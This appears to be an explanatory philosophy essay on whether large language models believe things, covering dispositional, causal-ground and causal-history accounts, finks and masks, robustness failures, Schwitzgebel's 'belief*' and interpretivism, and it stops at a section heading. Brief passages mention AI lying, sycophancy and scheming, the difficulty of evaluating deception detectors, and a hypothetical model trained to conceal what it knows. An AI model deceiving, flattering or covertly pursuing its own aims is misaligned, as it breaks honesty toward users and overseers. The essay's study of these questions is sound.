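# Belief in AI systems: whether the right behaviour is enough or the right causal history is needed

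## What is being asked when someone says an AI believes something

In philosophy, "belief" covers any case of taking something to be true, from religious conviction to the thought that there is a mug on the desk. People now say that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, believe and know things. For example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris". It gives the same answer when asked in German, or when asked which city the French government sits in. So people say the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. Whether they are right depends partly on what the models do and partly on what belief is, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

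Two hypothetical models would give the same answer to any question, and both say that Paris is the capital of France. Model A was trained on text that stated this fact many thousands of times, and the training left a lasting change inside the model that now produces the answer. Model B's training text never mentioned France. Its makers may have written a reply to every possible question in advance, so that the model only looks the replies up. Or a hardware fault may have scrambled its internal settings and, by chance, left them numerically identical to Model A's. If Model A believes that Paris is the capital of France, does Model B believe it too?

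### Belief, knowledge and dispositions

What someone believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. A belief attribution is a statement that a person, an animal or a machine believes a particular proposition. On the usual account, knowledge is a belief that is true and well supported. Philosophers still argue about what else knowledge requires, and a few doubt that it requires belief at all, but most hold that anything that knows Paris is the capital of France also believes it.

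A disposition is a readiness to act or react in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Belief is similar in at least one respect, since someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous still thinks so when ties are not on their mind. A thing's counterfactual behaviour is what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. Anyone who says that a model would answer the Paris question correctly however people asked it is making a claim about counterfactual behaviour, because nobody will ever ask the model every form of the question. Testers can only check a sample of that behaviour.

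### Three claims about what belief requires

People who disagree about Model B may be relying on different claims about belief.

- The behaviour claim: the right pattern of actual and counterfactual behaviour is enough for belief.
- The ground claim: belief also requires a present causal ground, a state now inside the system that actually produces the behaviour, and this state must be of the right kind.
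- The history claim: belief also requires a particular causal history, which means that the present state must have come about through the right past events, such as perception, learning or training.

Under the behaviour claim, Model B believes whatever Model A believes, however it came by its answers. Under the ground claim, Model B shares those beliefs if the freak accident produced it, because it then has the same inner workings as Model A. If it only looks up replies, it probably doesn't share them, although a defender can point out that the list of replies is also inside the machine and also produces the answers, so the verdict depends on what "the right kind" means. Under the history claim, the scrambled model has no belief about Paris, because nothing in its past connects its settings to Paris. The written-out replies do have a past that leads back to Paris, through makers who knew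 the answer, but the machine itself learned nothing in that past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks no more about it for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. Kai was ready to say it, had something in memory that led to the remark, and had read the fact somewhere. In people, these three things usually occur together, so people who talk about belief in everyday life have never had to settle which of them matters.

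The behaviour claim is most attractive when nobody knows what is inside the system. In an example from the same entry, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever he has in his head. Two families of theory build on this reaction. According to the dispositional analysis, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, in the ways typical of someone who believes it. According to interpretivism, a system's beliefs are those included in the best overall interpretation of its behaviour.

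Someone who holds the ground claim would refuse to attribute belief to a system that behaved perfectly but had the wrong things going on inside. It is easy to confuse this with the weaker claim that nothing could behave as Rudolfo does without a rich inner store of information about tax law and football. The weaker claim may be true, but a defender of the behaviour claim can accept it, since inner states would then matter only because they make the behaviour possible.

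A weaker claim than the history claim is that a belief must be the kind of state that certain things typically cause. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, often include this condition in their definition of belief. For example, looking at a red shirt in good light typically produces the belief that the shirt is red. The scrambled Model B could meet this condition, since further training would change its settings exactly as it would change Model A's. The history claim is about what actually produced the state, which differs between the two models.

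### History as part of belief and history as evidence for it

According to the history claim, having the right past is part of what believing is, just as coming from the right printing works is part of what being a banknote is, so that even a perfect forgery is not a banknote. Someone who rejects the claim can still treat a model's past as evidence of belief, as investigators treat a pilot's logbook as evidence that the pilot can fly. Hours in the air are excellent evidence of that ability, but they are not part of it, and a person who somehow picked up the skill overnight could still fly.

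This matters for reading experiments. If a researcher traces Model A's answer back to particular training documents, that is evidence that the model already had the information and did not guess. Someone who defends the behaviour claim can accept this evidence too. Testing the history claim itself means holding fixed everything about the present system, both its internal workings and its behaviour, and asking whether it would lack the belief if its past had been different. If history is only evidence, it adds nothing once the present system has been inspected completely enough.

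One motive for treating a state's past as more than evidence of what it represents is the need to explain error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of a state in a frog's nervous system that is set off by flies and occasionally by bees. Unless something makes the response to a bee a mistake, the state simply represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Many philosophers answer that the state has the function of responding to flies, and that it got this function from a history of selection, through evolution or learning. On this view, two states could play exactly the same role now yet represent different things because they have different pasts. Other philosophers deny that the remote past matters and consider only what a state tends to cause and what tends to cause it.

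A parallel question about behaviour is whether acting as though something is true is what belief is, or only an outward sign of it. There is also a position in between. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take from the philosopher William Child a distinction between two kinds of interpretivist. One kind holds that believing consists in being interpretable as a believer, while the other holds only that the two always go together.

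### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anything the model retains from the text is stored in its weights.

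Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, some of which show how a conversation goes. In a further step, people rank the model's answers, and developers adjust its weights to favour those ranked as more helpful or more honest.

Someone gives the finished model a prompt, which is the text it should respond to. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system usually draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of the draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Small changes of wording can also change the answer. Models A and B, with their perfect record, are therefore idealised. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look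 separately at the internal representations of real models and at their dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner cite them for the worry that answers which change from prompt to prompt are evidence against stable beliefs.

One set of weights can also produce many different characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David has secretly been seeking the same job, which Linda does not know. A plausible continuation has to keep track of what Linda believes, yet nobody would attribute her belief to the weights. The paper suggests that a chatbot's helpful assistant is another such character, and that it is more sensible to attribute beliefs to the assistant than to the network that produces it. It mentions a model that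 was fine-tuned on archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. On the paper's account, the training made it more likely that the assistant was someone living in the nineteenth century. It is then awkward to ask whether the *model* believes there are 38 states.

Philosophers disagree about what the believer would be. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a character may have its own beliefs, which arise in the exchange between user and model. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting character as an illusion, partly because computers in different cities may process successive steps of one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously attributes "quasi-beliefs" to something that lasts as long as a conversation thread.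 The choice of believer makes little practical difference for a question like the capital of France, since almost any character the weights produce will answer "Paris". It matters more for questions on which the characters would disagree.

### Carrying information and believing it

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects a short argument that models have beliefs as too simple. The argument is that models know the capital of France, and knowing something requires believing it. People can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France, but this shows only that the model carries the information. People can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals went by in the night, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

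A defender of the behaviour claim will answer that the dictionary has no beliefs because it draws no conclusions from its entries and makes no plans. A defender of the ground claim will add that only the reader uses the entries, and that a model might conceivably carry information without using it either. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for an inner state to represent something. The state must reliably carry the information, and the system must use it. For example, a model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is". Researchers can train a small program to read from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, which shows that the information is there. To show that the network uses this information, they have to erase it and check whether the network then gets verbs wrong, as it did in the experiments that Millière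 and Buckner describe.

Hofweber and colleagues think that even use is not enough for belief, because how a state came about also matters. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself the head chef of a French restaurant. A state inside a base model is there to help predict text, and if the text is full of some popular error, a state that helps predict the error is working as it should. So it is not a belief, even if it represents the world. But fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and the states that survive it do so partly because they contribute to truth. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states can be beliefs.

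If this is right, what training rewarded helps determine whether a state is a belief at all, as well as providing evidence about it. One weak point is that human raters reward what looks true to them, so it is unclear whether the states acquire the function of being true or of pleasing raters. A defender of the behaviour claim would reject the more basic assumption that a state needs a function from its history to count as a belief.

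### What hangs on the answer

To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false. If a chatbot names Lyon as the capital of France, it may be misinformed, playing a part in a story, or lying, but it can be lying only if it has a belief about the matter. Researchers also define *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) and *scheming* (covertly pursuing one's own aims) by a model's beliefs and intentions, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), testing a tool for detecting deception requires cases in which someone already knows that the model is deceiving, and it is hard to be sure of this because a description of a situation is enough to set a model role-playing. If models have no beliefs, they cannot lie, and they can be honest only in a thinner sense, such as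 being accurate.

Researchers often study belief in AI systems without settling the philosophical question of what belief is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats belief in purely predictive terms, asking whether a model's choices fit the beliefs elicited from it, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are.

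The question also matters for ethics. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model, have beliefs and desires on most theories of what those are. On one leading theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what they want, so if these agents have desires, things can go well or badly for them.

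The three claims also require different evidence. To find out whether the chatbot that named Lyon really believed the answer was Paris, a defender of the behaviour claim would ask it more questions, in as many settings as possible. A defender of the ground claim would want to look inside the network, and a defender of the history claim would want to do that and see the training records as well.

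## Belief as what one would do, from Ryle's skater to a chatbot

Asking a chatbot more questions in more settings can settle what it believes only if believing is a matter of how one would respond. Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known defence of that view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He describes a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others so without hesitation, objects when anyone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, warns other skaters and imagines the accidents that might happen. On Ryle's account, a person who is ready to do these things already believes that the ice is thin, and the belief is not something hidden behind them.

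The analysis is easier to test as a set of conditionals of the form "if C, the subject would do R", where C is a circumstance and R is a response:

- If a friend asked whether the ice was safe, she would say no.
- If she had to cross, she would stay close to the bank.
- If someone said that the ice was thick, she would object.
- If a child ran onto the ice, she would be frightened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-step procedure, which David Lewis introduced, for analysing everyday dispositions such as being poisonous. The first step replaces the everyday word with a statement of circumstances and responses, and the second asks what connects the two. The statement is fairly short for "poisonous", but it goes on indefinitely for "believes that the ice is thin", because belief shows itself in so many ways. H. H. Price called belief a "multiform disposition" for this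 reason in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, and counted hope, fear, surprise and inference among its signs as well as action.

### Adding desires, thoughts and feelings

What a person does about thin ice depends on what she wants. Robert Stalnaker therefore included desire in his definition of belief in *Inquiry* (1984), where someone believes that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, in a world where p and her other beliefs were true. A skater who wants to stay dry keeps to the bank, which would keep her dry if the ice were thin. A stuntman who wants a film of himself falling through the ice heads for the middle. By Stalnaker's definition, both believe that the ice is thin.

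Stalnaker defined desire in a matching way, as a disposition to act in ways that would get one what one wants if one's beliefs were true. But the same behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire. Someone who heads for the middle of the ice may think it is thin and want to fall in, or think it is thick and want to get across. Stalnaker concluded that his account had to mention causes as well as dispositions to act. A belief that the ice is thin must also be a state that thin ice would tend to cause under normal conditions.

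Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also explained belief by dispositions, but he included dispositions to have conscious experiences and to move to other mental states, as well as dispositions to behave. For example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He is disposed to say so and to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. He is also disposed to feel surprise if he finds the fridge empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Ryle's skater shudders and imagines disasters, so Schwitzgebel claims Ryle as a wavering early supporter of this broader account.

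None of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient by itself. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its stereotype, and someone has the belief if they match the stereotype well enough. He compares this to being hot-tempered, which is nothing more than being quick to flare up, slow to cool down and so on.

A person's dispositions can also match a belief only in part. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies to her friends that her son smokes marijuana, yet is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. On his account, once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

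### The trouble with "other things being equal"

Suppose the skater has lost her voice, so she says nothing when a friend asks whether the ice is safe. Or suppose a rival asks, and she tells him it is safe because she wants him to fall in. In both cases she still believes the ice is thin, but the first conditional on the list is false. Unless they are qualified, conditionals like these are false of almost every real believer.

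Adding a ceteris paribus clause ("other things being equal") does not repair the conditional if the clause means only "unless something prevents it", because the conditional then becomes true of people who lack the belief. A man who thinks the ice is a foot thick would also warn his friends unless something prevented him, and what prevents him is his belief that the ice is thick. Since the conditional is true of both him and the skater, it cannot explain the difference between them.

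So someone has to say what the clause covers. Earman and Roberts (1999) describe the same problem in economics. When demand rises and supply stays constant, the price goes up unless something interferes, and there seems little hope of finitely describing everything that would count as interference. For the skater, the list would start with her having a voice, hearing the question, knowing the language and not joking, and it would be hard to say where it stopped. *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions* (Båve 2019) presents a dilemma for a related theory about concepts. Listing every exception makes the analysis intolerably long, perhaps infinite, while covering them all with one general phrase seems to make it either false or trivial.

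A further problem for belief is that many entries on the list mention other mental states. The skater would warn the man *if she wanted him to be safe* and *if she thought he would listen*. Roderick Chisholm made this objection in 1957. In Schwitzgebel's illustration, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go and pick her up only if he wants to and is not too confused about the way. Peter Geach, also in 1957, used the example of Samuel Johnson, who once did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place. An onlooker who saw Johnson waiting there for a shower could not tell that he expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance. The analysis therefore explains one belief in terms of desires and other beliefs, which also need analysing. Price noticed a similar circle when he counted inference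 as a sign of belief, since inferring is itself a way of coming to believe something.

This circle is a fatal problem for anyone who hopes to replace all talk about minds with talk about behaviour. It isn't a problem for Schwitzgebel, who only wants to say when a person counts as believing one particular thing and sees nothing wrong with mentioning the person's other attitudes. Functionalists do want to escape the circle, so they try to define all the mental states together, by their relations to each other and to physical inputs and outputs. But as Schwitzgebel points out, they then include the typical causes of each state as well as its effects, because dispositions to behave are not enough to define the whole set.

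### Finks, masks and people who never show pain

Analysing dispositions as conditionals causes problems even where no mind is involved. A live wire is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined the electro-fink, a device attached to a dead wire, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes it live. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, although the wire is dead as long as nothing touches it. With the device in reverse, a live wire goes dead on contact, so the conditional is false although the wire is live. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains that the analysis therefore fails in both directions.

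The problem with Martin's wires can also arise for beliefs. If you ask someone in a windowless office whether it is raining, she may walk down the corridor, look out and say yes. It was true all along that she would say yes if asked, but she had no belief about the rain until she looked. Similarly, if a chatbot can search the web, the fact that it would answer a question correctly does not show that it had the answer beforehand.

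A disposition is masked when it stays in place but something blocks its effect. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone dropped it. The skater who lies to her rival is a similar case. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* names finks and masks as the two main types of counterexample to the conditional analysis, and reports that most philosophers now think the analysis is false.

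Lewis tried to repair the conditional analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). On his revised version, the thing must have some property of its own that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, if the thing kept that property for long enough. This deals with the electro-fink, because the dead wire has no such property until the device supplies one, but not with the packed glass, which keeps its brittle structure and still doesn't break. The repair matters for the question about belief because it adds a causal ground, a present state of the thing that helps to produce the response.

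In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam described the most extreme kind of masking. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as others do but have learned to suppress every wince and groan. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who have done this for so long that they no longer even admit to having pains. They may privately find a pain unbearable, but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. Putnam concluded that the statement that someone is in pain does not entail any statement about behaviour, not even one qualified by "normally".

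His example was pain, but we can imagine people who conceal all their beliefs in the same way. A dispositionalist can reply that their determination to hide their beliefs masks their dispositions without removing them, even if the mask is always there, just as sugar would still be soluble if every lump had a coat of wax. Schwitzgebel also replies that these people still have the thoughts and experiences of a believer, and that without those there would be no reason to call them believers. Someone who counts only outward behaviour cannot give this second reply, and has to rely on what these people would do if they stopped wanting to hide their beliefs.

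### Can anyone save the clause?

Schwitzgebel defends ceteris paribus clauses mainly by arguing that people use generalisations with exceptions all the time. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday, a foreign power is attacking the city or a freak snowstorm has closed the freeways. People don't think the generalisation is empty just because nobody can list every exception.

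He also describes how people decide which exceptions count against a belief. If a bomb would go off when Joe spoke, his silence about the beer does not count against his believing that it is there. If Joe tells a guest that he has no beer, and no outside pressure, lie or misunderstanding explains this, people naturally conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. The difference is that Joe would act like a believer again once the danger from the bomb was over, whereas an unexplained denial suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel considers turning this into a rule, but admits that the rule would only restate what a ceteris paribus clause already means. He relies on practised judgement instead, and accepts that it will leave some cases vague, such as when Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a type of beer.

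This answers the charge of emptiness. In almost every circumstance, the man who thinks the ice is a foot thick fails to act like someone who thinks it is thin, and no excuse specific to one situation can explain that. But Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype. Believing that it is 6.30 in the morning might lead someone to leap out of bed or to go back to sleep, depending on what they want and where they are. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena leads to hardly anything, except perhaps saying so when asked. They call the appeal to such answers a "quiz-game version" of the theory.

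Moore and Botterill are right that few actions go with the belief about Napoleon, but they make the stereotype sound thinner than it is. Someone with that belief would also be surprised to see his deathbed on a tour of Paris, and would conclude that he did not die in France. Their deeper objection is about exceptions. If something can interfere with a stereotype, something must normally produce it, and they think this underlying state is the belief.

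Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter test for ceteris paribus clauses in 1995. Whenever the circumstance occurs without the response, something must explain the failure, and it must also explain other things. This rules out excuses made up merely to save the generalisation. The skater's hatred of her rival passes the test because it also explains why she tore up his letters. Pietroski's *Other Things Being Equal* describes such explanations as real interfering factors, which people ignore when they state a law.

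By itself, the test accepts too many claims. It would accept the claim that, other things being equal, a kettle boils when someone whistles, because whenever someone whistles and the kettle stays cold, the fact that nobody has switched it on independently explains why. But a factor interferes only if it stops something that was otherwise going to happen. The kettle being off doesn't interfere in this sense, because whistling has no tendency to boil a kettle.

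So the test does bring causes back in. The skater's hatred interferes with her warning only if something in her would otherwise have produced one. More generally, when a response is missing, whether the believer has an excuse depends partly on whether anything inside her was going to produce it. Defenders of the behaviour claim could always accept that something inside makes the behaviour possible, but they can no longer ignore it altogether.

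Båve tries to do without the clause in his theory of what it takes to have a concept, such as *and*. Suppose someone considers inferring "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and has no motivating reason against doing so, meaning none of their beliefs and desires moves them not to. If they have the concept, they would immediately make the inference. They would also infer the combined statement from the two separate ones. These inferences are so easy that ordinary mistakes hardly arise. To allow for the occasional misfiring neuron, Båve requires only that these counterfactuals be true often enough over the relevant period.

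A similar account of belief might be that someone believes that Paris is the capital of France if, on considering the matter with no motivating reason against it, they would immediately judge that it is. This account has no open-ended clause, but it would not help a behaviourist, because considering and judging are mental events and Båve describes a motivating reason as a psychological and causal notion. It would also attribute too many beliefs to people. Båve points out that people often come to believe something obvious, such as that 2 = 2, only when they consider it. The counterfactual would be true of them before they considered it, just as it was true that the woman in the windowless office would say it was raining.

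### One fact asked in five ways

In this invented example, someone tests whether a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France by bringing up the fact in five ways.

- Asked plainly, it answers "Paris".
- Asked in Finnish, it gives the same answer in Finnish.
- Asked to play a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, it answers "Lyon".
- A company that runs a geography quiz has instructed it never to give away answers. Asked for the capital of France, it says that it can't tell, but offers the hint that the city is on the Seine.
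- A user asks for a two-day itinerary for a lobbyist who has to visit four French ministries. Nobody mentions the capital. The chatbot books a hotel in Lyon and puts all four meetings there.

The first two answers fit the stereotype, but the schoolboy's answer needs an excuse, and pretending is a familiar one. If the chatbot plays the schoolboy for fifty countries and never names the right capital by accident, its wrong answers are evidence that it has the right ones, since it has to avoid them. But this excuse assumes that the believer is the chatbot's usual assistant character. If the assistant is only one of many characters the model can produce, someone has to explain why its answers count rather than the schoolboy's.

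The quiz company's instruction looks like a mask, since the chatbot would name Paris without it. The case would be less clear if the developers had trained the model never to name the capital of France, because the obstacle would then be part of the model. Philosophers have usually held that a thing's own properties cannot mask its dispositions. On this view, if something in the structure of a glass stops it from breaking, the glass isn't fragile. *Unfinkable dispositions* considers a similar claim about finks. Lauren Ashwell argues, in an abstract in Bates College's *2025 Promotion and Tenure Awardees*, that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones. Beliefs seem to work as she says. Joe's stinginess is part of him, but nobody concludes from his silence that he has forgotten about the beer.

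The itinerary is the hardest to excuse. Nobody told the chatbot to pretend or to keep quiet, and nothing suggests it misunderstood the request. Price describes a man who says at two o'clock that a college quadrangle is square, and two minutes later is not at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than another. Price thinks the man was probably tired or flustered, but if he were always like this, people would doubt that he believed what he said. Similarly, the itinerary might be a slip in a long and complicated task. If the chatbot went wrong whenever a plan depended on the fact and nobody had mentioned it, its belief would amount to little more than an ability to answer a quiz question.

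All these verdicts assume that a chatbot has normal conditions. For a person, these are roughly understood: the person is awake and sober, understands the question and has no reason to lie. For a chatbot, they might be the conditions in which people most often use it. But companies commonly put their own instructions ahead of the user's text, so the usual conditions may include an instruction not to answer. Treating the conditions in which the chatbot answers best as normal would be too lenient, because if a model could name Paris in response to only one peculiar wording, all its other failures could be blamed on abnormal conditions.

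A more sensible choice is the conditions the developers trained it for. But this makes belief depend on the model's history. Two models with identical weights could have been trained for different conditions, and so have different normal conditions. One might then believe something the other did not, even though they would respond identically to everything. Someone who holds the behaviour claim cannot accept this.

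Desires are a problem too. Most excuses for people mention what they want, such as Joe's wish to keep his beer, but whether a chatbot wants anything is as controversial as whether it believes anything. Someone who excuses a chatbot's wrong answer by saying it was trying to please the user has attributed a desire to it in order to keep attributing a belief.

In Båve's theory, "often enough" allows for neural malfunctions, but chatbots normally answer with some randomness. A chatbot that names Paris in ninety-seven conversations out of a hundred has not malfunctioned in the other three. This need not rule out belief, since Schwitzgebel requires only that the response be likely, but someone has to decide how likely it must be.

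### What failures under rewording show

Critics of the idea that language models have minds often point out that a small change of wording can make a model fail. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy. They compare it to the case of a student who does well in his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in tests from other instructors. The tutor begins to suspect that he cheated, or that he memorised the answers to questions she had used before. The argument about models runs as follows:

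1. If a model has some ability, it should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one such task.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that the model has it.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this kind of argument can be informative. Their first objection is that a failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". But a model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the failure is more like bad eyesight than an inability to count.

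They also point out that people fail in similar ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother had died. Both mistakes have much the same explanation, that a familiar question sets off a familiar answer too quickly. Nobody infers from the mistake about Moses that people cannot reason, yet some users concluded from the mistake about the surgeon that the models could only regurgitate text.

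Researchers find it hard to tell whether a model has memorised a test, because developers rarely publish their training data. Researchers can write new questions, but it is unclear how different these must be from existing ones. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not be enough. People's performance also depends on what they have seen before.

Finally, philosophers have to decide how closely a believer must resemble a human being. People typically feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think of beliefs as stored representations, and their theory is so detailed that a system without this discomfort might have no beliefs. At the other extreme, even a chess computer might count as a believer under Daniel Dennett's interpretivism.

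These replies show that one failure proves little. They help less against a broad pattern of failures, and Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a catastrophic enough pattern would be strong evidence against an ability. Their first reply uses Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the internal capacity for a task, and performance, how well someone actually does it. This suits the ground claim, on which a belief could be present inside while the behaviour goes wrong. A dispositionalist cannot use this reply in the same way, because for her a missing response is a missing part of the belief unless there is an excuse. She has to express the hidden competence as further dispositions, for example that the model would count correctly if someone put spaces between the letters.

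### Schwitzgebel's verdict on language models

More than twenty years after his first paper, Schwitzgebel applied his account to AI in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that what an entity believes depends on what it does and would do, think and feel, not on the architecture that makes this possible. Its causal history doesn't matter either, unless the entity needs a particular history to have those dispositions at all, as it does under some theories of meaning and experience.

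Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up belief, so he thinks a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, like Geraldine. Grzankowski and colleagues think belief can be understood in undemanding terms, though they are much more cautious about consciousness. The two sides could therefore agree about everything a chatbot does, and agree that it feels nothing, but still disagree about whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France.

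Schwitzgebel expects people to go on disagreeing about machine consciousness for a long time. In the meantime he suggests a new term, "belief*", for a state that has the behavioural side of belief and makes no claim about experience. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

- It consistently says so when someone asks directly.
- It frequently says so when the fact bears on something else that it is writing.
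- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it or denies its obvious consequences.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to its answer.
- It remains stable in all this unless it meets new evidence.

He concluded that current language models do not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told him that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes that eggs were better. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and gave iron the atomic number 27. Then it listed the elements in order, with iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models have since replaced both, and Schwitzgebel wrote that the situation was changing fast. He already made an exception for widely known facts such as the capital of France, on which he found the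 models stable and good at drawing inferences. He thought this was probably enough for belief*.

Schwitzgebel could count Putnam's silent people as believers because they still had a believer's thoughts and experiences. The new term, belief*, makes hidden beliefs harder to account for, because it leaves out experiences and includes changes of cognitive state only through their links to behaviour. Suppose developers trained a model to be so secretive that no question or task would ever bring out what it had learned about France. Schwitzgebel would have to say either that the model has no belief* on the subject or that it would reveal one if someone undid the training, which would mean changing the model.

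He expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. If a nursing robot leaves pills in a drawer, someone moves them, and the next day the robot goes straight to that drawer, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks they are still there. He draws no sharp boundary between belief* and what he calls "wobbly responding". An attribution only has to be good enough for its purpose. By that standard, a company that needs quiz answers could say that the invented chatbot believes* that Paris is the capital of France, but a travel agency that had seen the hotel booking in Lyon would have reason to hesitate.

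## What a model's behaviour alone can show about its beliefs

People will say that a nursing robot thinks the pills are still in the drawer because saying so helps them predict where it will go. According to interpretivism, what they say is true if it belongs to the interpretation that makes best sense of everything the robot does and would do. Interpretivists don't need to list what a believer would do in each circumstance, so they avoid much of the trouble with "other things being equal" clauses. An action that fits an interpretation badly counts against it, but it may still be the best interpretation available.

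### Belief as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a stranger's language without a dictionary. She notices that he utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. If she knew that he believed it was raining, she could conclude that the sentence means "It's raining", but she can't find out what he believes until she understands what he says. Davidson proposed that she work out both together by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent, an assumption known as the principle of charity. He thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. But to be fully informed, she must know which things in the world cause the speaker to say what he says, so Davidson did not rely on behaviour alone.

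In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis set a similar problem, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs be roughly those that someone with his evidence ought to have, and that his beliefs and desires together give him good reasons for what he does.

Daniel Dennett's version of the view that behaviour is enough for belief is the easiest to apply to machines. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its moves from its circuits or program, but it is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he counts anything as a believer if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he added that a pattern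 in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item. Beliefs are real in this sense if they summarise a great deal of behaviour.

Interpretivists also face the problem Stalnaker met: the same behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire. A chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France might believe that the capital is Lyon and want to mislead people. The principle of charity rules out this kind of interpretation, and so does a preference for simple interpretations. An interpretivist therefore has to say which interpretations are allowed before claiming that one fits.

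Chalmers defines "quasi-belief" the way interpretivists define belief. A system quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An accountant can therefore ask whether a chatbot's sums are explained by a quasi-belief that a spreadsheet is in euros, without first settling whether chatbots have minds. Chalmers argues that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, in reply to critics who think models are too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs. A model's answers on some subjects may still be so unstable that it has no quasi-beliefs about them.

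### Inferring one degree of belief from sixteen answers

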